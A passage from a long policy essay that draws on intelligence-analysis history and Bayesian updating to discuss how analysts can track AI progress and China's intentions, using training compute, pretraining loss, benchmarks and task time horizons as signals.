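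The analysts' starting point was reasonable. Iraq had used chemical weapons, obstructed inspectors and failed to account for old stockpiles. Analysts had also underestimated Iraq before. In November 1990 they judged that it probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected, and from then on a lack of evidence no longer reassured them.

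They also had very little new information. Inspectors left Iraq in 1998, and afterwards the CIA had no dedicated sources of its own there reporting on these weapons. The commission found that analysts' suspicion gradually "hardened into a presumption". They began to require proof that Iraq didn't have the weapons, instead of looking for proof that it did.

Aluminium tubes were the most important evidence for an Iraqi nuclear programme. Most agencies believed that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge and gave too little weight to how much better they suited a rocket. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, and by then almost any answer from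 Iraq would have seemed to confirm that they were for centrifuges.

The same belief affected how agencies judged their human sources. Almost all the information on mobile biological weapons factories came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. CIA analysts trusted him partly because his story matched what they already thought. Several other sources said Iraq had no such weapons, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss contrary reports as disinformation. Frequent briefings made the problem worse, because several reports from one source could look like independent confirmation. A continuously updated log could have the same flaw if the people keeping it counted reports without checking where they came from.

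The commission mainly criticised the agencies for not writing a single paper in 12 years on the possibility that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons of mass destruction. They had relied on "inherited assumptions". The commission did not expect analysts to discover the truth. Only six or seven senior Iraqi officials probably knew that he had halted his programmes, and his own generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that he had no such weapons. But a paper on the possibility would have warned policymakers that another explanation existed, though it might not have changed the estimate.

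People still disagree about the role of politics. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. Carnegie Endowment (2004) argues that the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate suggests, but does not prove, that policymakers had undue influence. It also points to the Vice President's repeated visits to CIA headquarters. The commission did not cover how officials used the intelligence, which the Arms Control Association treats as a separate failure of policy. Pressure in 2002 may help explain why the estimate was so confident, but it can't explain why nobody had examined the alternative during the 1990s.

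### Three errors with different remedies

The government already had evidence that should have changed the forecast for the Soviet bomb. It needed analysts to compare the calcium reports with the geological surveys and judge which deserved more trust. More spying might have helped, but the agencies were not making good use of the evidence they had.

Better analysis would have helped less with the missile gap. Analysts could have given more weight to the lack of launch sites, and they did lower their forecasts as none turned up. But the dispute could not be settled until satellites provided a new way to collect evidence, because before then nobody could show that the Soviet Union was not hiding missiles somewhere in its vast territory.

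Analysts explained away missing evidence in Iraq as successful concealment, so a new satellite would probably not have corrected their estimate. They needed to decide in advance what they would expect to see if Iraq had disarmed. A key assumptions check is meant to prompt that thinking.

### Does the comparison with AI hold?

The uranium case has the closest parallel in AI. Analysts in the 1940s knew that the Soviet Union lacked good ore and believed that export restrictions were working, so they doubted evidence of rapid progress. An analyst today could make the same mistake by estimating China's AI capability from the number of advanced chips it can legally buy. Chinese developers might get more out of older chips, as Soviet engineers did with poor ore, or have chips that the analyst doesn't know about. If a Chinese model seems too good for the estimated computing power behind it, the analyst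 should check that estimate as well as the claims about the model.

Missiles had an agreed unit of measurement, which AI lacks. In 1960 the agencies counted launchers, because each one implied a set of fuel stores, guidance equipment and other support. Their forecasts for 1963 ranged from 200 to 700 launchers, but the same photographs could test them all because every agency was forecasting the same quantity. Training compute measures what went into an AI model, but it is a poor guide to how well the developer used it. Benchmark scores measure performance, but one model may be better at coding and another at science, so an analyst's estimate of a country's lead depends on which tests they choose.

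AI development is also harder to detect. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere leaves debris that a plane can collect thousands of kilometres away, but a training run leaves nothing comparable. Satellites can find large data centres, but their photographs can't show how capable the models inside are. Developers release many of their models, and outsiders can test those directly, whereas American analysts in the 1950s had never seen a Soviet ICBM. But a released model shows only the minimum a developer can do, because the developer may have kept a better one private.

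Software can also spread faster than weapons because it can be copied. Stolen secrets helped Soviet scientists, but they still had to mine uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights skips the equivalent work. In September 1961 analysts could be fairly confident that the Soviet ICBM force would not grow much in the next few months, because the Soviet Union was still testing its next missile, which probably would not be ready until the second half of 1962. A rival's AI capability could jump in the time it takes to copy some files, even if the rival still lacked the data centres to use the model widely.

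Disputes about AI also need to be settled faster than the missile gap dispute, which lasted about four years. After that long, a dispute over two AI models would probably no longer matter. Agencies could save time by agreeing in advance which tests they will use and what result would prove each side wrong.

The Iraq case is most relevant to judging China's intentions, which nobody can photograph or test. Saddam Hussein kept up the appearance of hidden weapons partly because he feared looking weak to Iran. A Chinese laboratory that stops publishing could be hiding a breakthrough or a disappointing model. Many officials in Washington speak of an AI race, so an analyst may find it awkward to argue that China isn't trying to win one. Agencies could assign someone to make that case in writing every year and list the evidence they would expect to see if it were true.

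## How can a stream of evidence be turned into revised odds?

Iraq's statement that its aluminium tubes were for rockets was weak evidence either way, because a country would have said this whether it was making rockets or hiding a nuclear programme. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, lets analysts quantify the strength of a piece of evidence and calculate how far it should move the odds. They can repeat the calculation whenever new evidence arrives.

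### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1, and a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, or even odds. In this form the rule needs only one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Suppose analysts think a certain test result has a 60% chance of appearing this year if AI is heading for superintelligence, but only a 20% chance if progress is about to level off. The ratio is then 3. Chances of 6% and 2% would give the same ratio, so a result that was unlikely under both hypotheses can still be good evidence. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers the odds of the first hypothesis.

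Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* gives the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, the ratio is 2. An analyst who had put the chance of war at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should double those odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%, which is still low because the starting odds were so low.

Zlotnick, who worked at the CIA, also thought the rule would make it easier for analysts to change their minds. Each week they judge only how likely the new evidence would be if war were coming, and how likely it would be if war weren't. They don't have to declare whether they still expect a war, so they have less reason to defend what they said last week.

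### The eight worlds, before and after

The same arithmetic works for Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts start with a 50% chance of superintelligence, a 60% chance that catching up is easy and a 40% chance that China is racing. They treat the three questions as independent, so knowing the answer to one doesn't change the odds on the others. World 1 combines superintelligence, hard catch-up and a racing China, so its probability is 50% × 40% × 40%, or 8%.

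First, an AI system makes a research advance that specialists had thought was years away. The analysts judge this three times as probable if superintelligence is coming as if it is not, so the odds of superintelligence rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. Then a small foreign team reproduces a leading model's main new ability within weeks. The analysts judge this twice as probable if catching up is easy as if it is not, so the odds of easy catch-up rise from 3:2 to 3:1, or 75%. The chance that China is racing stays at 40%.

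| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Before | Multiplier | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | 8% | 3 | 7.5% |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | 12% | 3 | 11.25% |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | 12% | 6 | 22.5% |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | 18% | 6 | 33.75% |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | 8% | 1 | 2.5% |
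| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | 12% | 1 | 3.75% |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | 12% | 2 | 7.5% |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | 18% | 2 | 11.25% |

World 1 becomes slightly less likely even though superintelligence becomes much more likely. Multiplying World 1's 8 by 3 gives 24, but doing this for all eight worlds, each with its own multiplier, gives a total of 320, and 24 is 7.5% of that. World 3's probability almost doubles because both pieces of evidence favour it.

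The evidence has slightly weakened the case for a new Manhattan Project, which is a policy for World 1, and added to the case for the stronger cyber and biological defences of World 3. A minister who heard only that superintelligence now looks more likely might still order the Manhattan Project.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a laboratory publishes impressive test results, and analysts starting from even odds score them at 3 in favour of superintelligence. A week later a think tank publishes a report based on the same data, and the analysts score that at 3 as well. The odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%, but the report added no new evidence, so the estimate should have stayed at 3 to 1, or 75%. On the scale of probability words that American agencies use, counting the same data twice has moved the judgement from "likely" to "very likely".

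To prevent this, analysts should score each item given the ones they have already counted. Once the laboratory has published, a think tank will probably write about the results whichever future is coming, so its report has a ratio of about 1. If the think tank had rerun the tests itself, its report would deserve a higher ratio. A ratio of 1.5 would bring the estimate to 82%.

The CIA ran into this problem in its first trial of the method. Zlotnick explains in *A Theorem for Prediction* that the agency's model counted events rather than reports, because otherwise a minor event with heavy coverage would outweigh an important one with little. Successive photographs of a missile site under construction counted as one item, as did a run of broadcasts on one propaganda theme. The drawback is that merging reports leaves fewer items, so the starting odds influence the result more.

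### When the three questions are linked

In reality, Beijing is more likely to race if it thinks superintelligence is within reach. Suppose China has a 60% chance of racing if superintelligence is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the chance of superintelligence is 50%, the overall chance of racing is still 40%, so the three starting estimates are unchanged. But the surprising research advance now raises the chance that China is racing from 40% to 50%, even though the advance has no direct connection to China.

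The linked version also makes a different world the most likely. World 3 ends at 33.75% and World 4 at 22.5%, the reverse of the figures in the table. Sullivan and Feldman would probably favor racing defensively in World 3 but see a somewhat stronger case for holding back in World 4. Two teams could therefore agree on every starting estimate and every piece of evidence and still recommend different policies, because one had assumed independence without noticing.

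This kind of link depends on what Chinese leaders believe, and they could be wrong about the technology. If analysts discovered a secret Chinese crash programme, they should raise the odds of superintelligence only to the extent that they think Beijing knows something they don't.

Some evidence bears on several questions at once. A much cheaper way to train models, for example, could both speed up progress and help rivals catch up. Analysts can estimate how probable the evidence would be in each of the eight worlds, multiply each world's probability by that estimate, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. This requires more judgements, but analysts no longer have to treat the questions as separate.

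The weight of one item of evidence can also depend on the items before it. Zlotnick describes a big power that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. The threats have already ruled out a calm outcome, so the only plausible alternative to invasion is heavy pressure just short of it. Troop movements are almost as likely under heavy pressure as under invasion, so the ratio falls to about 1. The same problem could arise with "bounded" AI progress, which includes both a halt this year and several more years of rapid gains before a halt. One strong result counts against an early halt. After ten, a later halt is the only plausible form of bounded progress, and an eleventh strong result does little to distinguish it from superintelligence.

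### The CIA's trials

In the summer of 1967, the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence tried Bayes' rule on the months before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, calculating the odds that the Soviet Union would soon send strategic missiles to Cuba. It set the starting odds, as of January 1962, at 10 to 1 against. Moscow had never sent such missiles to another country, and aerial photographs had not confirmed any of more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba. By mid-September the evidence had moved the odds to 3 to 1 against, and by the end of the first week of October they were even. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missiles.

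Zlotnick points out that the mid-September figure agreed with the estimate the agencies had published at the time. The calculation would have added a warning that the odds were moving fast. But the team scored the evidence five years later, already knowing how the crisis had ended.

Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* reports on a trial without that advantage. In August 1969 several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack on China within a month. Six senior analysts from different CIA offices gave estimates of the chance ranging from 20% to 85%. Each week in September they estimated it again in the usual way and listed the events that had influenced them, such as Moscow not having called up reservists. The organisers merged the lists, and each analyst judged how probable every event would be if war was coming and if it wasn't. A modified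 version of Bayes' rule then produced a second estimate for each analyst.

The Soviet Union did not attack. For five of the six analysts, the calculated estimate was always lower than the intuitive one, and therefore closer to the truth. The other analyst had started at 85%, and his calculated estimates were always higher than his intuitive ones. A single case is weak evidence for the method. The five had all started at 40% or below, so the result would look the same if the calculation had simply exaggerated what each analyst already believed. Fisk also variously describes the attack as a major offensive, a nuclear attack and an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capabilities, so some of the early disagreement may have come from analysts interpreting the question differently.

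The trial was more successful as a way of keeping records. At first the analysts accused each other of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check whether this was true. Later they could see from the records exactly where they differed. When the Soviet premier visited Beijing that September, for example, one analyst considered the trip irrelevant and another took it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

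The CIA then moved from experiments to regular reports. In late 1973 its Office of Political Research started a weekly series on whether North Vietnam would launch a major attack on the South. That October a conventional estimate had put the chance of an offensive in the 1974 dry season at roughly even, according to *North Vietnamese Intentions* (Stearman, 1973). Most participants spent half an hour to two hours a week on the scoring, according to an internal critique by the CIA (1974). Several complained that the formula was giving them uncomfortably low probabilities, but their own estimates tended to fall to similar levels within a week or two.

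The weekly reports stopped on 13 June 1974, and no major offensive had begun. A conventional estimate from May 1974, which the CIA has since declassified, judged one unlikely through June 1975. North Vietnam captured Saigon in April 1975, which would have been the best test of the office's weekly scoring had it continued.

From autumn 1974 to June 1976 the office ran a similar series on the Middle East. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives an example of how small most revisions could be. An analyst puts the chance that Israel is planning an offensive against Syria at 10%. Israel's finance minister then says the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks a minister would be 99% likely to say this if an attack was coming and 80% likely otherwise, a ratio of about 1.24, so the chance rises to 12%. Across the series, the calculations generally moved towards "no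 hostilities" sooner than the analysts' intuition did. Schweitzer admits that without an actual attack it was hard to know whether the method could predict one.

### Problems the trials uncovered

Analysts scored events, so a quiet week left them with nothing to score. According to the CIA critique, this was the most serious threat to the method's validity, because a lack of news can itself be evidence. Schweitzer's office partly solved the problem by adding an item for analysts to estimate how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that only the scored events would occur.

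Analysts of China could do the same. Suppose that in any quarter they have a 40% chance of spotting a huge new training centre if China is racing and a 10% chance if it isn't. A quarter without a sighting is then two-thirds as likely if China is racing (60%) as if it isn't (90%), which lowers the estimated chance of racing from 40% to 31%. But if the analysts think China would hide the centre so well that they had only a 15% chance of spotting it, the estimate falls only to 39%. The Iraq analysts made a similar assumption about concealment. Writing down the 15% at least lets someone else challenge it.

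Evidence about intentions also goes out of date. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said publicly that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed them had to allow that they might change their minds by the autumn. Schweitzer's office always asked about the next 30 days, so it dropped old scores and recalculated from a fixed span of recent evidence. A Chinese spending decision from 2024 may likewise be weak evidence of what Beijing will want in 2027.

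Evidence that changes the outcome needs different treatment from evidence that reflects it. In 1962, President Kennedy warned several times that the United States would take a grave view of missiles in Cuba, hoping to keep them out. An analyst who applied the rule mechanically would raise the odds of missiles, because Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if he feared that missiles were coming. For such cases, Zlotnick advises analysts to imagine that the odds were even before the event and ask what they would be after it. The same approach suits American decisions on chip exports, which change China's ability to catch up.

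Unreliable reports are even harder to weigh. The Cuba team discounted them with a rough formula, which cut a ratio of 1.5 to about 1.2 if the source was 50% reliable. But an analyst can reason in a circle, distrusting refugees who report missiles because he doesn't believe the missiles exist. To avoid this, the team asked only how much more likely refugees would be to make such a report if missiles were on the way than if they weren't, instead of asking whether the report was true.

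### Why the method did not become routine

The CIA's methods staff were pleased with the results. In *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs*, Heuer (1978) recalls that analysts usually started out sceptical or hostile but came to think the work worthwhile. Heuer, who ran the division responsible, still expected the narrative essay to remain the main form of intelligence estimate. When policymakers asked what would happen in Yugoslavia after Tito's death, a list of competing hypotheses could answer only part of the question.

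The procedure also worked worst in a crisis, when leaders most needed it. The best analysts were then too busy with ordinary reporting to score evidence, and the Middle East reports were at least three days old when readers received them. Schweitzer adds that the method needs clearly distinct outcomes and plenty of data. A few analysts skewed their scores to get the result they wanted, so the office took their names off the calculated estimates and gave them a separate chart for their hunches.

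New methods depended heavily on individual sponsors. William Colby, the CIA director, had suggested the Bayesian project himself, and Heuer says Colby's support "opened many doors". A related experiment at the Defense Intelligence Agency faded after its sponsors left. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) recounts that the agency began putting percentages on judgements in some of its reports in January 1976. It surveyed 750 readers, and most of the 128 who replied liked the numbers, but interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence in 1977 found little demand for numerical scales. The practice probably lasted only until about the end of the decade.

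Lack of demand was still a problem 40 years later. Between 2010 and 2020 the intelligence community ran a classified prediction market. Officials traded contracts on future events, and the prices served as probabilities. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than traditional reports, but by one estimate analysts cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. Sixty per cent pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as a lack of career incentives to use the market, and 56% to a lack of interest in probabilities. Only 8% thought difficulty of use was a major reason. Better software would therefore probably not have saved the market, and might not have saved the Bayesian reports either.

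### What forecasting tournaments add

The CIA trials covered a few questions on which almost nothing happened. Much more evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that the intelligence community's research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 volunteers who answered 481 questions about world events and could change their answers at any time. The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the square of the gap between 100% and the probability given to the correct answer. Total confidence in the right answer scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 and total confidence in the wrong answer scores 2.

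| How forecasters revised | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Small steps, often | 0.292 |
| Large steps, often | 0.374 |
| Small steps, rarely | 0.394 |
| Large steps, rarely | 0.432 |

The average volunteer made two forecasts per question and changed their estimate by 20 percentage points at a time. "Superforecasters", whom the organisers chose from the top 2% each season, made about five forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 11 points at a time.

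Forecasters who took small steps did better mainly because their first estimates were good and needed less correction, so an agency can't get the same results by telling analysts to make smaller changes. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every revision 30% smaller, accuracy fell by up to 4%. Slightly larger revisions would have helped most forecasters, though only a little. Frequent revisers started no better than others but improved as the weeks passed.

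Training can help with both. The organisers randomly chose about half the volunteers for an hour of instruction on topics such as finding out how often similar events had happened before. The trained group's revisions were 12% smaller and about 15% more frequent, and its forecasts were 8–10% more accurate.

Bayes' rule already produces small revisions when the evidence is weak. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 moves an even chance to only 55%. Six independent items of that strength have almost the same effect as one item with a ratio of 3, but an analyst who waits for a dramatic item may miss them. Psychologists at the University of Michigan found that people tend to add up evidence too cautiously. In an experiment that Zlotnick describes, participants scored a series of events in an imaginary crisis. When their own ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 that war was coming, they typically estimated 2 to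 1.

The tournament is an imperfect guide to AI. Half its questions closed within 81 days, whereas assumptions about AI may take years to test. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that small steps may suit events that unfold gradually better than those in fields such as drug trials, where a few announcements contain most of the information. A major AI model release may be more like a trial result.

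### Invented numbers and missing worlds

Critics of the CIA trials objected that analysts were making up the likelihood ratios. The same objection applies to AI, because nobody can look up how often AI systems make surprising research advances in worlds where superintelligence is coming. Zlotnick replied that analysts who write only in words disagree just as much about what evidence means, but hide it. He also recommended repeating the calculation with different figures to see which conclusions stay the same.

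In the eight-world example, suppose the analysts can agree only that the first ratio is between 2 and 5 and the second between 1.5 and 3. The probability of World 3 still rises from 12% to between 18% and 27%, a finding they could defend to a minister. The probability of World 1 is now between 5% and 10%, so they can't tell whether it has risen or fallen and should leave it out.

The same test partly addresses the concern about false precision. Several analysts in the Defense Intelligence Agency's experiment worried that readers would mistake a percentage for a measurement, and a figure such as 33.75% encourages that mistake. Rounding and ranges help. So does reporting how far the evidence has moved the odds, which Zlotnick suggested for cases where the starting odds were mostly guesswork. Readers who start at 20% and 80% will end at 43% and 92% after applying the same ratio of 3. They can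 agree on how strong the new evidence was even though they still disagree about superintelligence.

Bayes' rule protects less against outcomes that nobody listed. Schweitzer quotes the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke as saying that the enemy always seems to have three options and usually takes the fourth. The office's Middle East series ended after Lebanon's internal troubles had pushed the Arab-Israeli conflict into the background, and none of its four hypotheses was about Lebanon.

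Analysts can leave room for surprises by reserving some probability for "none of these". That probability must be more than zero, because multiplying zero by any ratio still gives zero. They could limit the eight worlds to futures in which the United States and China lead in AI, and set aside 5% for everything else. Suppose a developer in a third country then released the world's best model. If the analysts had given this a 1% chance in each of the eight worlds and a 40% chance otherwise, the 5% would rise to 68%. They would then need new questions to work out what the new world was like.

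## Which signals would show that AI progress is speeding up or levelling off?

Analysts can measure the pace of AI progress at each stage of a model's life. A developer buys or rents chips, trains a base model on a huge collection of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The developer then tests the model, sells access to it and, increasingly, uses it to help build the next one. Several signs that people have taken as proof of a plateau since 2024 had a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning they were about as likely to appear under continued rapid progress as under a plateau.

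### Training compute and spending

Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on two numbers. Developers rarely publish the total, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion FLOP a second, so the total at full speed would be about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so the true figure is probably about a third of that.

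Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. For most of these models, that is at most about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. An analyst who watched only training compute would have missed most of the progress since then.

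Observers have already mistaken a pause in compute for a plateau. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their latest large training runs. Anthropic had also stopped mentioning a release date for Claude 3.5 Opus, its largest planned model. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis said instead that the model worked well and that Anthropic was using it privately to improve a smaller model that cost less to run.

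The same thing happened in 2025, when GPT-4.5 disappointed and OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor. Continuing the trend of earlier GPT models would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. Transformer reports an estimate that such a run would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments, and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve models.

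Better methods can achieve more with the same amount of computing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that improved algorithms alone cut the cost of running a model at a given level of performance about threefold a year. If training became cheaper at the same rate, the same budget would buy about nine times as much training after two years.

Revenue is another input to AI progress because it helps pay for the next training run. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But revenue could keep growing for years after technical progress stopped, as more customers adopted existing models.

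Fewer chip orders would be weak evidence of a plateau, since a developer might be short of electricity or cash. The evidence would be stronger if a developer with plenty of chips completed a much larger training run and gained little from it, even after further training, and a second developer then got the same result.

### OpenAI's loss record

During pretraining, a model reads text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gave a probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Averaging this over a text gives the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. The loss would be 0.69 if the model gave every correct token a 50% chance, and 0 if it gave each one a 100% chance. Developers calculate the loss on held-out text, which is kept out of the training data so that the model can't have memorised it.

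In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* of the loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. The loss was measured on held-out OpenAI computer code. Pachocki linked particular levels of loss to the abilities that appeared at those levels.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Abilities at this level |
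|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | A run of groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 (not yet reached) | About 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects them to be transformative |

The middle column is converted from OpenAI's figures, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as developers usually do. The probabilities rise only slightly, and, as Pachocki himself says, nobody could have predicted from them that a model would start solving famous problems at 0.76. Analysts can use loss to tell that new abilities are probably coming, but not which ones.

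METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, then measured how the pace had changed by fitting two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

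This is surprising, because standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, with each tenfold increase in compute lowering the loss by less than the one before. Something must have changed at OpenAI, and the important question for strategy is whether it can continue.

Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only to a lesser extent to AI automating the work. He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. He thinks AI could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, much as it has in mathematics.

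On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was simply catching up. In gw's view, the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. This fits Pachocki's explanation fairly well, and analysts can test it. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should fall more slowly again once it has used up the backlog. If AI is now driving the research, the loss should keep falling as fast or even faster.

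The record may also exaggerate the change. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI has admitted that it had little text held out from training. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it also changed how it divides text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress before 2026 and make the later fall look steeper.

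### Why a flat loss curve is not a plateau

Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining, for example through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers used it to create reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit on AI development.

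OpenAI's models illustrate his objection. IT之家 gives Kaplan's figures for their loss alongside their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

o3 was a huge improvement on GPT-4o, but its loss was barely different. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 12 points below o3. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. An agency that relied on loss would have reported a plateau during a period of rapid progress.

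A flattening curve could mislead analysts in the future too. No model can reach a loss of 0, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly near this minimum, while each small reduction brings a larger gain in intelligence. A flat loss would therefore suggest a plateau only if reinforcement learning had also stopped producing gains.

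Losses are difficult to compare between companies because most use different held-out text and divide it into tokens differently. With OpenAI's permission, however, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same text and tokens as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported a loss of 0.819, which it described as similar to that model's. An agency with access to several developers could arrange the same kind of test for all of them.

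### Why benchmarks wear out

Benchmark scores measure the finished model, including what it learned from reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI combines many of these scores into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts old and new models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Epoch AI's table shows the best score rising from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 158.5 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, though both figures are uncertain by a few points.

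The acceleration in 2024 coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and appeared in three of the four measures Epoch AI examined. The exception was based on WeirdML, a benchmark that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused their training on conditions like these, which may be why progress there was steady. Companies choose what to train for partly by looking at popular benchmarks, so progress can speed up on several benchmarks at once without speeding up in every other ability.

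A benchmark becomes less useful for tracking progress when the best models can answer nearly everything on it. Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount every year and its score follows the S-shaped curve that test designers often use. Its yearly scores might be 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 3 even though progress never slowed. Faulty questions make this worse, because a perfect model will score only 95% if the answer key is wrong on 5% of the questions.

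Leaked questions distort a benchmark in the opposite direction, by raising scores without any gain in ability. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software faults, had both problems. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the automatic checks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Passing the checks was also a poor guide to quality. METR's *Notes* report that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed.

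High scores on an index don't guarantee that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

Analysts can avoid most false plateaus by ignoring any benchmark on which the best models score above about 90%. Stalled scores would be much better evidence of a real slowdown if the best models were still failing half the questions, the questions were sound, and several developers had stalled on several such tests for a year or more.

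### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's time horizon measures AI against the time people need for a task. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model try the same tasks and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a three-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person three hours, however long the model itself takes.

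| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | 16 hours |

The Mythos figure comes from Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and the others come from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time for recent models was about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

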